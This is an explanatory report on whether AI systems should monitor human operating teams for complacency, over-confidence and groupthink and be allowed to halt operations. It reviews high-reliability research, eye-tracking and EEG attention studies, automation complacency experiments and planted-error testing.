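# AI systems that watch human teams for complacency, over-confidence and groupthink, and whether they should be able to halt operations

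## Where does the idea come from, and what does it claim?

In 2018 the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich proposed that AI systems should continuously watch the people who run high-risk operations for signs of complacency, over-confidence and uniform thinking, and should have the power to stop the work if they find any. Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University and a pioneer of machine learning, made the proposal in a single paragraph of a three-page note, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*.

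In this report, a monitor is the AI system that watches the human team, not a system the team operates, such as a ship's missile defences or a reactor's control software. Halt authority is the power to stop an operation without first getting a person's consent. A monitor could detect complacency very well and still use halt authority badly, so evidence that it detects complacency is not enough to show that it should have that authority.

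Dietterich began with the premise that powerful technology magnifies human failings, and that AI in weapons, surgery or power grids will magnify the failings of whoever deploys it. He concluded that engineers should build AI systems that share the habits of the most reliable human organisations, and that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot become reliable (his example was face recognition in police body cameras). He also proposed that the AI should monitor the organisation itself, which is the idea this report examines.

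### The Vincennes and the organisations that rarely fail

Dietterich came to the subject through the case of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis automated air-defence system, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. In the slides of an undated talk, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, he attributed the failure to Aegis and its crew together, who mistook the airliner for an attacker despite its transponder signal. He had read about the case in *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Scharre describes how the US Navy afterwards overhauled its Aegis crew training and adopted many practices of what researchers call high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents.

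Research on high-reliability organisations began at Berkeley in the mid-1980s. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Karlene Roberts recalls that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin wanted to know how organisations with many opportunities to fail had avoided failure. They studied the Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, mostly by close observation, because nobody yet knew enough to write a useful questionnaire. In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the findings into five practices, and Dietterich based his note on those five.

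1. Preoccupation with failure. Staff treat each slip and near miss as news about the whole system, and a long quiet spell as a sign that they have stopped looking hard enough. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper, mentions a sailor who won a commendation for reporting a lost tool, although his report grounded every aircraft.
2. Reluctance to simplify. Managers hire people with unusual training, rotate jobs and hold adversarial reviews, so that an odd event gets more than one explanation. At Diablo Canyon, according to the handout *Organizing for Reliable Work*, staff remind themselves that they have neither experienced nor worked out all the ways in which the plant could fail.
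3. Sensitivity to operations. A small group always has a detailed picture of what the system is doing, and keeps asking whether the known inputs explain it.
4. Commitment to resilience. Teams rehearse surprises and practise combining familiar procedures in new ways.
5. Under-specification of structures, which Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed deference to expertise. Decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank, and anyone may raise an alarm and halt operations.

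The idea of giving a machine authority to halt operations comes from the last of these practices. The list of states to watch for comes from the preoccupation with failure. Weick and Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected*, argue that success narrows what people perceive, makes them over-confident in current methods and silences opposing views, and that the resulting complacency lets small problems grow. If they are right, a good safety record is itself a hazard, and a team that has one is badly placed to notice the danger. This is a reason to want an observer from outside the team, but it doesn't establish that the observer should be a machine.

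*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains the Vincennes shootdown differently. It points to software development decisions made long before the ship met the airliner, in an acquisition process that leaves much of the programming to contractors and gives the eventual users little say. On this account, a system monitoring the crew would have missed the people whose decisions led to the shootdown.

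### Perrow's thesis and the quarrel over the evidence

The sociologist Charles Perrow had already given a more general reason for doubt. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, he argued that some technologies will have catastrophic accidents however well people run them. The blog post *High-reliability organizations* quotes him on Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators." He blamed two properties of such technologies. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Adding safety devices does not solve the problem, since each device is one more part that can interact with the rest.

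Perrow's thesis gives two reasons to doubt the proposal. If the system causes the accident, an alert and modest crew may have it anyway. A monitor with the authority to halt operations is also another safety device, which can fail in its own ways. Three Mile Island gives a small example of this risk. Two pressure gauges disagreed, and Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) point out in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that the extra instrument added to the operators' confusion.

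*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1998), by Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts of the Berkeley group, grants that Perrow's idea of a "normal" accident seems well grounded in both experience and theory. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld answered that attentive people can understand more of a system's complexity and can loosen its coupling by interrupting it. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a later attempt by Samir Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile Perrow's view with high-reliability theory. On this account, a good record breeds complacency over the years, and daily practice drifts away from written procedure. High-reliability practices slow the drift, but if it goes far enough and an emergency then demands tight coordination, the crew can no longer handle the system, and the kind of accident Perrow described follows. Perrow rejected this reconciliation. According to *Reconciliation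 can lead to better application* (2009), a rejoinder to him, he maintained that such accidents are inevitable with or without high-reliability practices, and that time has no bearing on complexity and coupling.

Of the two theories, drift better supports the idea of a monitor, because it treats complacency as a definite part of the lead-up to a disaster. It also implies that much of what matters develops over months rather than within a single shift.

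*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) questions the evidence that the five practices prevent accidents. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good safety records and then wrote down what those organisations did. Statisticians call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means picking cases by the outcome one hopes to explain. The paper argues that this method cannot show that the practices produced the safety record, or that they would work elsewhere. The organisations also had unusual advantages. Their staff knew nearly everything technical about their work, and the technology changed slowly. The researchers watched the aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain can cancel flying in bad weather without much consequence. Most firms have neither the stable technology nor the freedom to wait.

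The political scientist Scott Sagan made a different criticism, based on a history of alarming near misses in the handling of American nuclear weapons, though there has never been an accidental nuclear detonation. Leveson and colleagues note that his cases can be read as evidence of either luck or robust defences, and that neither theory provides a way to tell which reading is right. They also criticise Perrow's scheme, which classes nuclear weapons and aircraft as especially accident-prone and oil refineries as safer, although airliners seldom crash and refineries have a poor record. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems to be tightly coupled because he knew that they had accidents.

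The defenders have a partial answer. Roberts points to six criteria, set out by Rochlin in 1993, that define a high-reliability organisation by the demands on it. It must be safe to be allowed to continue, it must also deliver a high level of service, it cannot easily trade one for the other, and it cannot learn by trial and error because it may not get another trial after the first error. An organisation could meet these criteria and still have an accident, so in principle they permit the comparison that Leveson and colleagues find missing. But Roberts concedes that most research in the field "still selects on the dependent variable". The five practices are therefore best taken as informed hypotheses from close observers, which makes it uncertain what Dietterich's monitor should look for when it checks for "threats to high reliability".

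### Two versions of the proposal

In the November 2018 text, Dietterich lists nine problems that AI, as it improves, should be able to detect in a team: over-confidence, reduced attention, complacency, inertia, homogeneity, bullheadedness, hubris, headstrong acts and self-importance. He then writes, "When these are detected, the AI system should be empowered to halt operations."

He revised the note for AIhub, a website about AI research, which published it in April 2019 as *Robust human organizations*. The same nine problems appear, but the sentence tying the halt to their detection has gone. Dietterich now argues by analogy: any human member of a high-reliability organisation who spots a problem can halt operations, so the AI system should have that power too. (Perrow has also disappeared from the text.)

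The revision changes both the trigger for stopping work and the justification. In the 2018 version, the machine stops the work because it has found a fault in the people. In the 2019 version, it may stop the work for any problem a human colleague might spot, including a leaking valve, on the grounds that a colleague could do the same. That analogy is easier to accept for leaking valves but strained for hubris, because a sailor who waves off a landing has normally seen something wrong on the deck or with the aircraft, rather than judged the air boss's character.

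Leveson and colleagues describe a further limit on the human power to halt operations. The lowest-ranking seaman on a carrier can abort a landing but has no other power over it. The decision can only move the operation towards a safe state, meaning a condition in which it can stay stopped without harm. Aborting a landing is riskier at a busy airport, where pilots who did so have come close to hitting aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Dietterich's slides reflect this limit more closely than either version of the note. In the slides, the monitor looks for communication failures and misunderstandings, and if teamwork is breaking down it should "abort mission and switch to a safe backup plan", which assumes that a safe backup plan exists.

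### Telling the states apart

Dietterich did not define his nine problems, and several overlap. Bullheadedness, headstrong acts and self-importance are hard to separate from hubris, and inertia can come from complacency or from a group's unwillingness to reopen a question. Groupthink is not on the list, but soon afterwards, in Marion Neumann's *AI Profiles* interview (2019), he named it as a common reason teams fixate on a wrong explanation. Seven states are distinct enough to test, and a hypothetical example shows how they differ.

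A supervisor, two operators and an engineer are on the night shift in the control room of a power plant. The diagnostic software on the main console has been right for two years. Tonight a tank is slowly leaking water, and the software has not detected it.

Reduced attention means that an operator looks at and takes in less because of fatigue, distraction or long, uneventful watching. Six hours into a dull shift, the first operator has not looked at the level gauge for twenty minutes.

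The second operator is wide awake, but she no longer compares the software's diagnosis with the gauges because doing so has found no discrepancy in two years. This is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants, usually after it has worked well for a long time. If the software almost never failed, the same lack of checking would be reasonable and wouldn't count as complacency.

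Suppose she does look and sees the level falling, but concludes that the gauge must be broken because the software shows no alarm. This is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alarm, despite available evidence to the contrary. It differs from complacency, in which the operator fails to gather the evidence.

The supervisor agrees about the gauge and says he is 95 per cent sure. When he has been that sure in the past, he has been right seven times in ten. Over-confidence is being more certain of a belief than one's record of being right supports. One night cannot establish it, because an over-confident man may well be right about this gauge. Hubris is lasting over-confidence in a person with power, combined with contempt for advice and warnings. It would describe the supervisor if he had spent the past year dismissing the engineer's objections.

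Suppose an engineer on a team of four privately suspects a leak, but says nothing because the other three have settled on a faulty gauge and he doesn't want to spoil the agreement. The psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for a group's tendency to put agreement ahead of weighing alternatives. Homogeneity of judgement looks the same to an observer, but it arises because team members tend to make the same errors, whether or not they feel pressure to agree. Asking each of the four for a written diagnosis in a separate room can distinguish the two. The engineer will write "leak" if groupthink was the problem, but all four will write "faulty gauge" if they trained on a simulator that never included this leak. The sociologist Barry Turner, whom Roberts quotes by way of Weick, caricatured whole organisations in similar terms, saying that they coordinate by getting their decision-makers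 to neglect the same things.

In every variant the crew carries on while the tank drains. An observer who saw only that could not tell whether the crew needed a rested operator, a second gauge or an engineer less willing to back down.

### Four premises

To get from the control room to halt authority, Dietterich's argument needs four premises, and he defends none of them at length.

1. The states are real and contribute to accidents. High-reliability research makes this plausible, but its method of choosing cases leaves the causal claim open, and Perrow would add that a cured team can still have the accident.

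2. A machine can detect the states with tolerable error. Dietterich offered this as a forecast about improving technology. In his slides he graded the AI of the time on its work within human teams and gave it a C for situational awareness and for detecting anomalies, and a D for explaining them. He gave no grade for recognising hubris.

3. Halting is a safe and worthwhile response. It requires a safe state to halt in, and a stop that costs less than the danger it averts. Aboard the Vincennes a halt would have meant a cruiser holding its fire against what the crew took for an attacker, which was the right course that day and on another might have lost the ship.

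4. The machine should hold the authority itself, instead of only advising. A monitor that suspects the supervisor of hubris could tell the supervisor, or his superior, and leave the decision there. Dietterich's own position is less settled than the note suggests. Eleven days after the AIhub text appeared, he told Neumann that the human team leader should have ultimate responsibility, and that the leader could delegate the taking of a particular action to the AI system. A leader can delegate a halt in advance, much as a captain can tell the crew to wake him against his later protests. Whether the leader may also take the power back is a question he left open, and a supervisor in the grip of hubris is the person most likely to try.

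## Can a machine tell when operators have stopped paying attention or stopped checking?

Researchers have measured attention for decades, with some success, because cameras and electrodes can record changes in a person who stops looking. Complacency is harder to measure. The second operator in the control room no longer compares the software's diagnosis with the gauges, but she is awake and facing her console. A monitor therefore has to detect both when an operator isn't looking and when she is looking without evaluating what she sees.

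Sensors on the eyes, scalp or wrist mostly provide evidence about whether an operator is looking. Evidence about whether she is checking comes mostly from her work: how long she spends on it, what she asks for, and whether she notices a planted error.

### From eye movements and brain waves to an estimate of attention

Systems that estimate attention, including the simple ones already fitted to cars, work in roughly the same way. A sensor records a signal, and software cuts it into short windows and computes a few numbers, called features, for each. Researchers label some of the windows with the person's state, such as alert or drowsy. A machine-learning program then finds a rule that links the features to the labels and applies it to new windows.

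An eye tracker measures fixations, the pauses in which the eye takes in detail; saccades, the quick jumps between fixations; blinks; pupil width; and PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyes are closed. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Software then splits the signal into frequency bands, including theta (4 to 8 cycles a second), alpha (8 to 12) and beta (12 to 30). A smartwatch shines light into the skin to detect the change in blood volume with each pulse, and uses the timing of the pulses to calculate heart rate and the variation between beats. Researchers use both as rough signs of arousal and effort.

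Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues (2026), in *Combining EEG and eye-tracking for cognitive and physiological states monitoring*, reviewed 47 studies that recorded the eyes and the brain at the same time. When vigilance (sustained attention) falls, PERCLOS and alpha activity rise and saccades become slower and shorter. As people grow drowsy, theta activity rises too and the gaze drifts away from its target. A microsleep, an involuntary lapse of a few seconds, is easy to detect because the eyes are more than 80 per cent closed and saccades stop altogether.

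Milder states are harder to tell apart because their signs overlap. Theta activity rose in studies of stress, fatigue, falling vigilance, drowsiness and heavy mental workload, so a monitor that relied on it could confuse a drowsy operator with one working hard on an emergency. Pupil size helps, since the pupil narrows with fatigue and widens with workload, but it also responds to screen brightness. Researchers therefore combine signals. The table gives four results from the review, as the percentage of cases the program classified correctly.

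| State and task | People | Levels to tell apart | Eyes only | EEG only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance, monotonous simulated driving | 60 | 4 | 76 | 83 | 89 |
| Vigilance, colour-word test | 9 | 2 | 77 | 92 | 97 |
| Mind-wandering, virtual-reality classroom | 27 | 2 | 77 | 70 | 84 |
| Mental workload, pilots working with drones | 14 | 3 | 56 | 67 | 66 |

Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time with four equally common levels, 33 per cent with three and 50 per cent with two, so all these programs did better than guessing. Combining the signals usually helped.

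The figures are weak evidence of how well these systems would work in a control room. The 97 per cent comes from a test of nine people naming colours. Seven of the reviewed studies used one signal to label the other. For example, they treated the EEG as correct and tested whether eye measurements could reproduce it. A high score on such a test shows that the two instruments agree, but not that either of them measures attention.

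People also differ, so a program trained on some operators may be less accurate on others. Most of the studies pooled everyone's recordings before splitting them into training and test sets, so segments from the same person could be in both. Rivas-Vidal and colleagues found few tests on people who were not in the training data, and accuracy in those was typically lower. In the workload study with 14 people, the EEG score fell from 67 per cent to 56 per cent when the program was tested on someone new. An employer could get round this by calibrating the monitor to each operator, but that would require labelled recordings of every operator while attentive and while inattentive.

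In two small studies, people's gaze became more scattered as they tired, but in another, sleep-deprived American air force pilots largely kept to their practised scanning pattern. A monitor that looks for a scattered gaze may therefore miss fatigue in the highly trained people who run hazardous technology.

Relieving operators on a fixed rota is a cheaper alternative to sensors. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) argues from research in aviation, healthcare and security that attention falls quickly over time whatever a person's skill or motivation, and that training and willpower can't prevent it. If that is right, time on task predicts much of what electrodes would detect, and a monitor justifies its cost only if it catches people whose attention fades sooner than the rota assumes. The accuracy figures in the table compare sensors only with each other, so they don't show how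 much any sensor would improve on a rota.

### Warnings that nobody noticed

A monitor might do better at a narrower task, such as detecting whether the operator noticed a particular warning. Controllers at Tokyo's Haneda airport missed a blinking warning before a runway collision in 2024. *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025) cites that accident as the reason for trying to recognise such misses from eye movements.

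Twenty-six postgraduate students took part in the study. They didn't need experience as controllers, but they trained until they could identify eight types of warning without a mistake. Each student then watched a 50-minute recording of simulated air traffic and counted the aircraft entering, landing and taking off. Meanwhile, 189 warnings appeared one at a time for ten seconds each, and the student had to record the type of each one.

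The students failed to record a warning correctly 532 times, or about one warning in nine. In 328 of these cases, about six in ten, they never looked at the warning. In 109 they looked at it but recorded nothing, which psychologists call "look but fail to see", and in 95 they recorded the wrong type. An eye tracker and a map of the screen can show directly that a student never looked at a warning, with no need to infer what the student was thinking.

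Li and colleagues then trained seven machine-learning programs to classify warnings as correctly detected or as one of the three kinds of failure. The best program was right 74 per cent of the time using eye movements alone. Accuracy rose to 79 per cent when the programs also used data on whether a warning had come straight after another. Li and Li's conference version of the work, *Vigilant Air Traffic Control*, also reports the 74 per cent figure.

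The average combines very different results for each outcome. The programs were almost perfect at recognising warnings that nobody had looked at, but the researchers had defined that outcome by the absence of any fixation, and fixations were among the programs' inputs. The results were much weaker for warnings that students did look at. For every program, at least 36 per cent of the warnings it classed as correctly detected were really failures.

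Even those weaker results may overstate how well the program works. For warnings that a student recorded, the researchers collected eye movements only up to the moment of recording, but for the others they used the full ten seconds. The length of the sample therefore depended on the outcome the program had to predict, and features such as the number of blinks increase with that length. The researchers also pooled all 26 students for training and testing, and report no separate test on new people. Their experiment gives good support for using a monitor to detect when a warning has been on the screen for, say, eight seconds without anyone looking at it, but much weaker support for using one to judge whether a person who looked has understood.

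### How steady automation teaches people to stop looking

The founding experiment on complacency is by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Participants did several tasks at once in a flight simulation. An automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and participants were supposed to notice when it occasionally failed to deal with a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

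After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. When watching the gauges was their only task, participants in both conditions caught failures very efficiently. The lapse therefore required both constant reliability and other work competing for attention. This is evidence against treating complacency as a kind of sleepiness, because these participants were busy and had moved their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it.

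Raja Parasuraman's later review with Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that practice alone does not cure it. Training and instructions also did not prevent automation bias (following the machine against other evidence), which affected teams as well as individuals. If the usual remedies work poorly, there is more reason to want a check from outside the team.

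The best-known death linked to this kind of complacency happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the operator had failed to do so because she was looking at her phone throughout the trip. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency.

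In Tempe, the operator had become so complacent that she was not watching the road. An inward-facing camera was recording her, and the difficulty was that Uber rarely reviewed such recordings, though it could have. A fairly crude gaze monitor could have raised an alarm well before the collision. The crash is therefore strong evidence that detecting inattention can matter, but it is less informative about people who keep their eyes on the work.

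### Thirty-six programmers who did look

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied that harder case. They asked 36 people who knew at least the basics of the programming language Python to build small pieces of software with an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits code on request. Each participant did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a visible failure for another, and code with a silent defect for the other. Code with a visible failure failed an automatic check and had a comment identifying the problem. Code with a silent defect passed the check but broke one of the written requirements.

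The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions and guaranteed nothing more. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and edit anything before handing the work over. Throughout, they wore eye-tracking glasses and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures, while the computer logged every keystroke and cursor movement.

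In one task, a program had to subtract refunds from a member's bill, but the defective version failed to subtract them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge exposed the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund revealed it, because the balance should then have been zero.

Of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result, participants fixed the defect in 28 and handed over faulty code in 43. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had succeeded, so asking participants how sure they were would have given a monitor almost no information about whether they had fixed the defect. Their confidence did not change significantly after they saw their first-round results, although they fixed more defects in the second round (18 of 35, against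 10 of 36).

The body sensors did little better. The pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use. None of the watch's heart or breathing measures reliably separated fixed defects from missed ones, or flawed code from sound code. They did show a gradual fall in arousal as the session went on.

Gaze gave conflicting results. Across all participants, people who fixed a defect made fewer fixations a minute than people who missed one. But when the 16 participants who had fixed one silent defect and missed the other were each compared with themselves, they made more fixations a minute on the task where they fixed the defect. A rule learned from the whole group would therefore have wrongly predicted which defect these participants would miss.

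Two simpler measures did differ between success and failure. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they fixed the defect, they also spent more of that time not typing (62 per cent, against 43 per cent), presumably because they were reading or thinking. Many workplace programs treat an idle keyboard as a sign of slacking, and this evidence suggests they would tend to flag people who were doing the job properly.

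Part of the extra five minutes is a result of noticing a defect, because a participant who notices one still has to repair it and test the repair. The total time is also known only at the end. A monitor that has to decide whether to let a piece of work through would need a measure of how long the person spent before accepting it, and the study doesn't show how well that shorter measure would perform.

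The most discouraging finding for monitoring is that the unsuccessful participants did so much checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the compulsory check. In 23 tasks they made only generic extra checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 tasks they tested a risk specific to the requirements, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect. Five times the participant had that evidence on the screen and misread it.

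A monitor that counted checks would have approved nearly all of this work. To do better, it would need to judge whether a given test could have exposed the defect, which requires a good idea of what might be wrong with the code. A system that could do that could often find and report the defect itself, without assessing the programmer. This favours Dietterich's 2019 version of the proposal, in which the machine may stop work for any problem it finds, over the version in which it stops work because it finds fault with the people.

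Missing a defect does not prove complacency either. Participants fixed 75 per cent of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8 per cent in the hardest one. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, says that error detection depends on how detectable the error is, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. A beginner who studies code for half an hour and misses a subtle defect needs training or help, and stopping the work would not improve her attention.

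Visible failures seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and over the whole experiment participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one (40 per cent against 39), so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up in larger studies, a warning from a monitor would do very little to keep people vigilant, because its effect would fade after a single uneventful task.

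The participants' own ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were mildly informative, unlike their confidence. The ratings averaged 4.1 out of five when participants fixed the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. They were useful mainly for comparing a person with his or her own usual level, since one person's four meant much the same as another's three. An operator whose answer could halt the shift would have a reason to distort it, which people in a laboratory do not.

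### Reading vigilance from the work

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose signs of lapsed attention or checking that an employer could track without body sensors. The paper is about people who supervise AI agents and approve one request after another until they hardly read them, but the signs would suit any job in which a person reviews a machine's output. The paper draws on earlier human factors research for these signs and does not test them.

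Review time is the simplest signal. If reviewers spend steadily less time on each item while approving the same share, or spend no longer on complicated items than on simple ones, their attention may be slipping. The programming study supports this in part, since time was the best single separator it found. But a reviewer who has seen 500 similar items may also be faster because of practice.

The rate of disagreement is more ambiguous. A reviewer who once rejected one item in ten and now rejects one in a hundred may have started deferring to the machine, or the machine may have improved. It is impossible to tell which from the rate unless someone else independently checks a sample of the approved items.

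Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching whether the reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, because someone who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. This seems right, but the programmers kept asking questions and testing while they missed the defect. Frequent requests are therefore weaker evidence that a reviewer is checking properly than a lack of requests is that they have stopped.

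The remaining proposal is to plant known errors in the machine's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. Because the employer knows the right answer in advance, the test shows directly whether the reviewer missed an error. It therefore avoids the main weakness of the other signs, such as a long pause or a low rejection rate, which need interpretation. When reviewers miss planted errors, Mitchell and colleagues recommend a break, a change of task or retraining. They also mention "guardian agents", AI systems that would watch the interaction and alert or assist the person. All of these responses are much milder than halting the operation.

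Airports have used planted errors in routine work for many years. Many baggage scanners have a feature called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button on seeing a threat, and the software then shows that the picture was artificial. It also reports misses. This shows that planted errors can be used at scale during real work, in a job where real threats are so rare that an employer could otherwise wait years to learn whether a screener would catch one.

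The method is practical for X-ray screening because a fake gun in an image cannot hurt anybody and disappears at the press of a button. Faking a fault in a reactor is harder. An engineer could put a false reading on a display, but operators might act on it, and staff would have to make sure it was gone before anyone relied on that gauge again.

Such a test needs many planted errors to be reliable, which limits how quickly it can work. Suppose a sound reviewer catches 80 per cent of planted errors and one who has stopped evaluating catches 50 per cent. If an employer plants five errors in a shift and raises an alarm whenever a reviewer catches two or fewer, the alarm will go off for half of the lapsed reviewers and 6 per cent of the sound ones. With 20 planted errors and an alarm at 12 or fewer, it will go off for 87 per cent of the lapsed reviewers and 3 per cent of the sound ones.

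Planting twenty artificial faults in one night would disrupt most control rooms, and spreading them over a month would show only the average for that month. The calculation also assumes that all the planted errors are equally difficult. In the programming study, the difficulty of the defect made more difference than anything else, so an employer would first have to test each planted error on people known to be alert. Planted errors are therefore much better for judging whether a crew's checking has deteriorated since the spring than for deciding whether to stop work at four in the morning.

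Planted errors also make people somewhat more attentive, which is probably good. People encounter more faults, so they have more reason to keep looking. After seeing the first-round results, one of the programmers suspected a trap in the questions and checked more carefully from then on.

### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise automatic systems, objected in 2000 to the assumption, made so far in this discussion, that less checking is worse. Nobody can watch everything all the time, so an operator who seldom checks a machine that seldom fails may be dividing her attention sensibly. She will occasionally miss a failure, but so would someone who divided attention in the best possible way. To show that she is complacent, an investigator must first work out how often she ought to check, and then show that she checks less often.

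The objection applies to many cases in everyday work. Li and colleagues cite a study of American air traffic control in which 44 per cent of conflict alerts and 61 per cent of low-altitude warnings required no action from the controller. Several participants in the programming research said they checked less when little was at stake, and one described the experiment's tasks as low-stakes.

A small example shows what a standard would involve. The operator in the control room can compare the software's diagnosis with the level gauge whenever she likes, but each comparison takes her away from other work. We can count that lost work as one unit of loss (c = 1). Suppose the software misses a leak once in every 500 hours (f = 1/500), and each hour a leak goes unnoticed causes a loss of 1,000 units (L = 1,000).

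If she looks every T hours, the looking costs c/T units an hour. A leak starts, on average, halfway between two looks, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 hours, and the expected loss from leaks is f × L × T/2 units an hour. The total is

c/T + fLT/2,

which is smallest when T = √(2c/fL). With the numbers above, she should look once an hour, at a total cost of 2 units an hour. Looking every two hours would cost 2.5 units. Looking every 20 minutes would cost 3.3, so by this standard the anxious operator does worse than the lax one.

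If the software improves and misses a leak only once in 2,000 hours, the best interval doubles to two hours. The operator who looks every two hours was checking too little before the improvement and is checking exactly enough after it, but a camera pointed at her would record the same behaviour in both cases.

The best interval between checks also depends on other quantities. According to the Cognitive Dynamics Lab, which simulates such choices, operators should check more often when missing a change would cause larger losses or when the information is quicker to access. A slower main task also justifies more checking, because each look then adds proportionally less time to the work. A monitor would have to know all of these quantities and update them during the shift.

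A monitoring system would also need the right model of the task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied the same kind of reasoning to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated, and found that the best checking strategy didn't depend on how reliable the automation was. In the control-room example, reliability matters a great deal. Both results can be correct, because the effect of reliability depends on how losses occur. If catching a fault only helps within, say, ten seconds, the best strategy is either to check every ten seconds or not to check at all, and moderate changes in reliability don't change which is better. If losses build up gradually, as with a leak, the best interval between checks gets longer as the machine becomes more reliable.

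The same paper also reanalysed data from the earlier experiments that established automation complacency. People with constant, highly reliable automation were less efficient at monitoring than the model's standard, which fits the usual account of complacency. But they became more efficient over time, when they should have become less efficient if the automation's good record had been lulling them. At least some of the poor monitoring may therefore have occurred because people were still learning an unfamiliar task.

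The objection does not excuse every operator who has stopped looking. Two years without a known failure amount to 17,520 hours. A common statistical rule of thumb divides three by the number of trouble-free hours to give an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. Here that limit is one missed leak in 5,840 hours. At that cautious rate, and with the same costs as before, the operator should still look about every three and a half hours. The first operator is well within that interval, having last looked at the gauge 20 minutes ago, but the second has stopped comparing altogether and is well outside it.

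That calculation, though, relies on a clean record, which means little unless people were checking the diagnoses. If the whole crew stopped comparing them with the gauges a year ago, the software may have missed small leaks without anyone noticing, and the last 8,760 hours are no evidence that it works. Planted errors can't supply that evidence, because they measure how well people catch faults, not how often the software makes them. To know how much checking is enough, the plant has to keep independently auditing a sample of the software's diagnoses. Without access to such an audit, a monitor can report that the second operator has not looked at the gauge since yesterday, but it has no basis for calling her complacent.

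## Can over-confidence and hubris be measured?

Over-confidence ought to be easier to measure than complacency. To call an operator complacent, a monitor has to know how often she should check a gauge. To call her over-confident, it has to compare how sure she says she is with how often she is right. If she says she is 90 per cent sure that the gauge is broken, someone can inspect it and record whether she was right, and a few dozen such results are enough to be useful. But the beliefs that matter most in hazardous work concern disasters, which happen too rarely to provide many results. Hubris is a different problem because it is a judgement of a person's character, and researchers have mostly looked for it in how leaders talk.

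### Three kinds of over-confidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy separated three things that researchers had been calling overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes he got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too certain that a belief is accurate. To test for it, researchers ask people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90 per cent sure contains the true figure. Moore and Healy report that these ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

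The first two kinds often move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but think they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse. Moore and Healy argue that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so their guesses stay close to what they expected beforehand. Suppose a woman expects everyone to get five out of ten on a quiz, but it is easy and everyone gets nine. She might guess eight for herself and seven for the others. Without being vain, she has underestimated her score and wrongly concluded that she beat the rest. Similarly, a crew that has an unexpectedly hard month will tend to overestimate how well it did, even if everyone on it thinks sensibly. Such a crew needs to see its results rather than be told to be humble.

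Measuring overplacement would be of little use, since a crew can be the best in the fleet and still be running a risk it doesn't recognise. A monitor could score overestimation by asking a team how many of its next 50 repairs will pass inspection. Overprecision is the most promising measure, partly because Moore and Healy found that it persists across more kinds of task than the other two.

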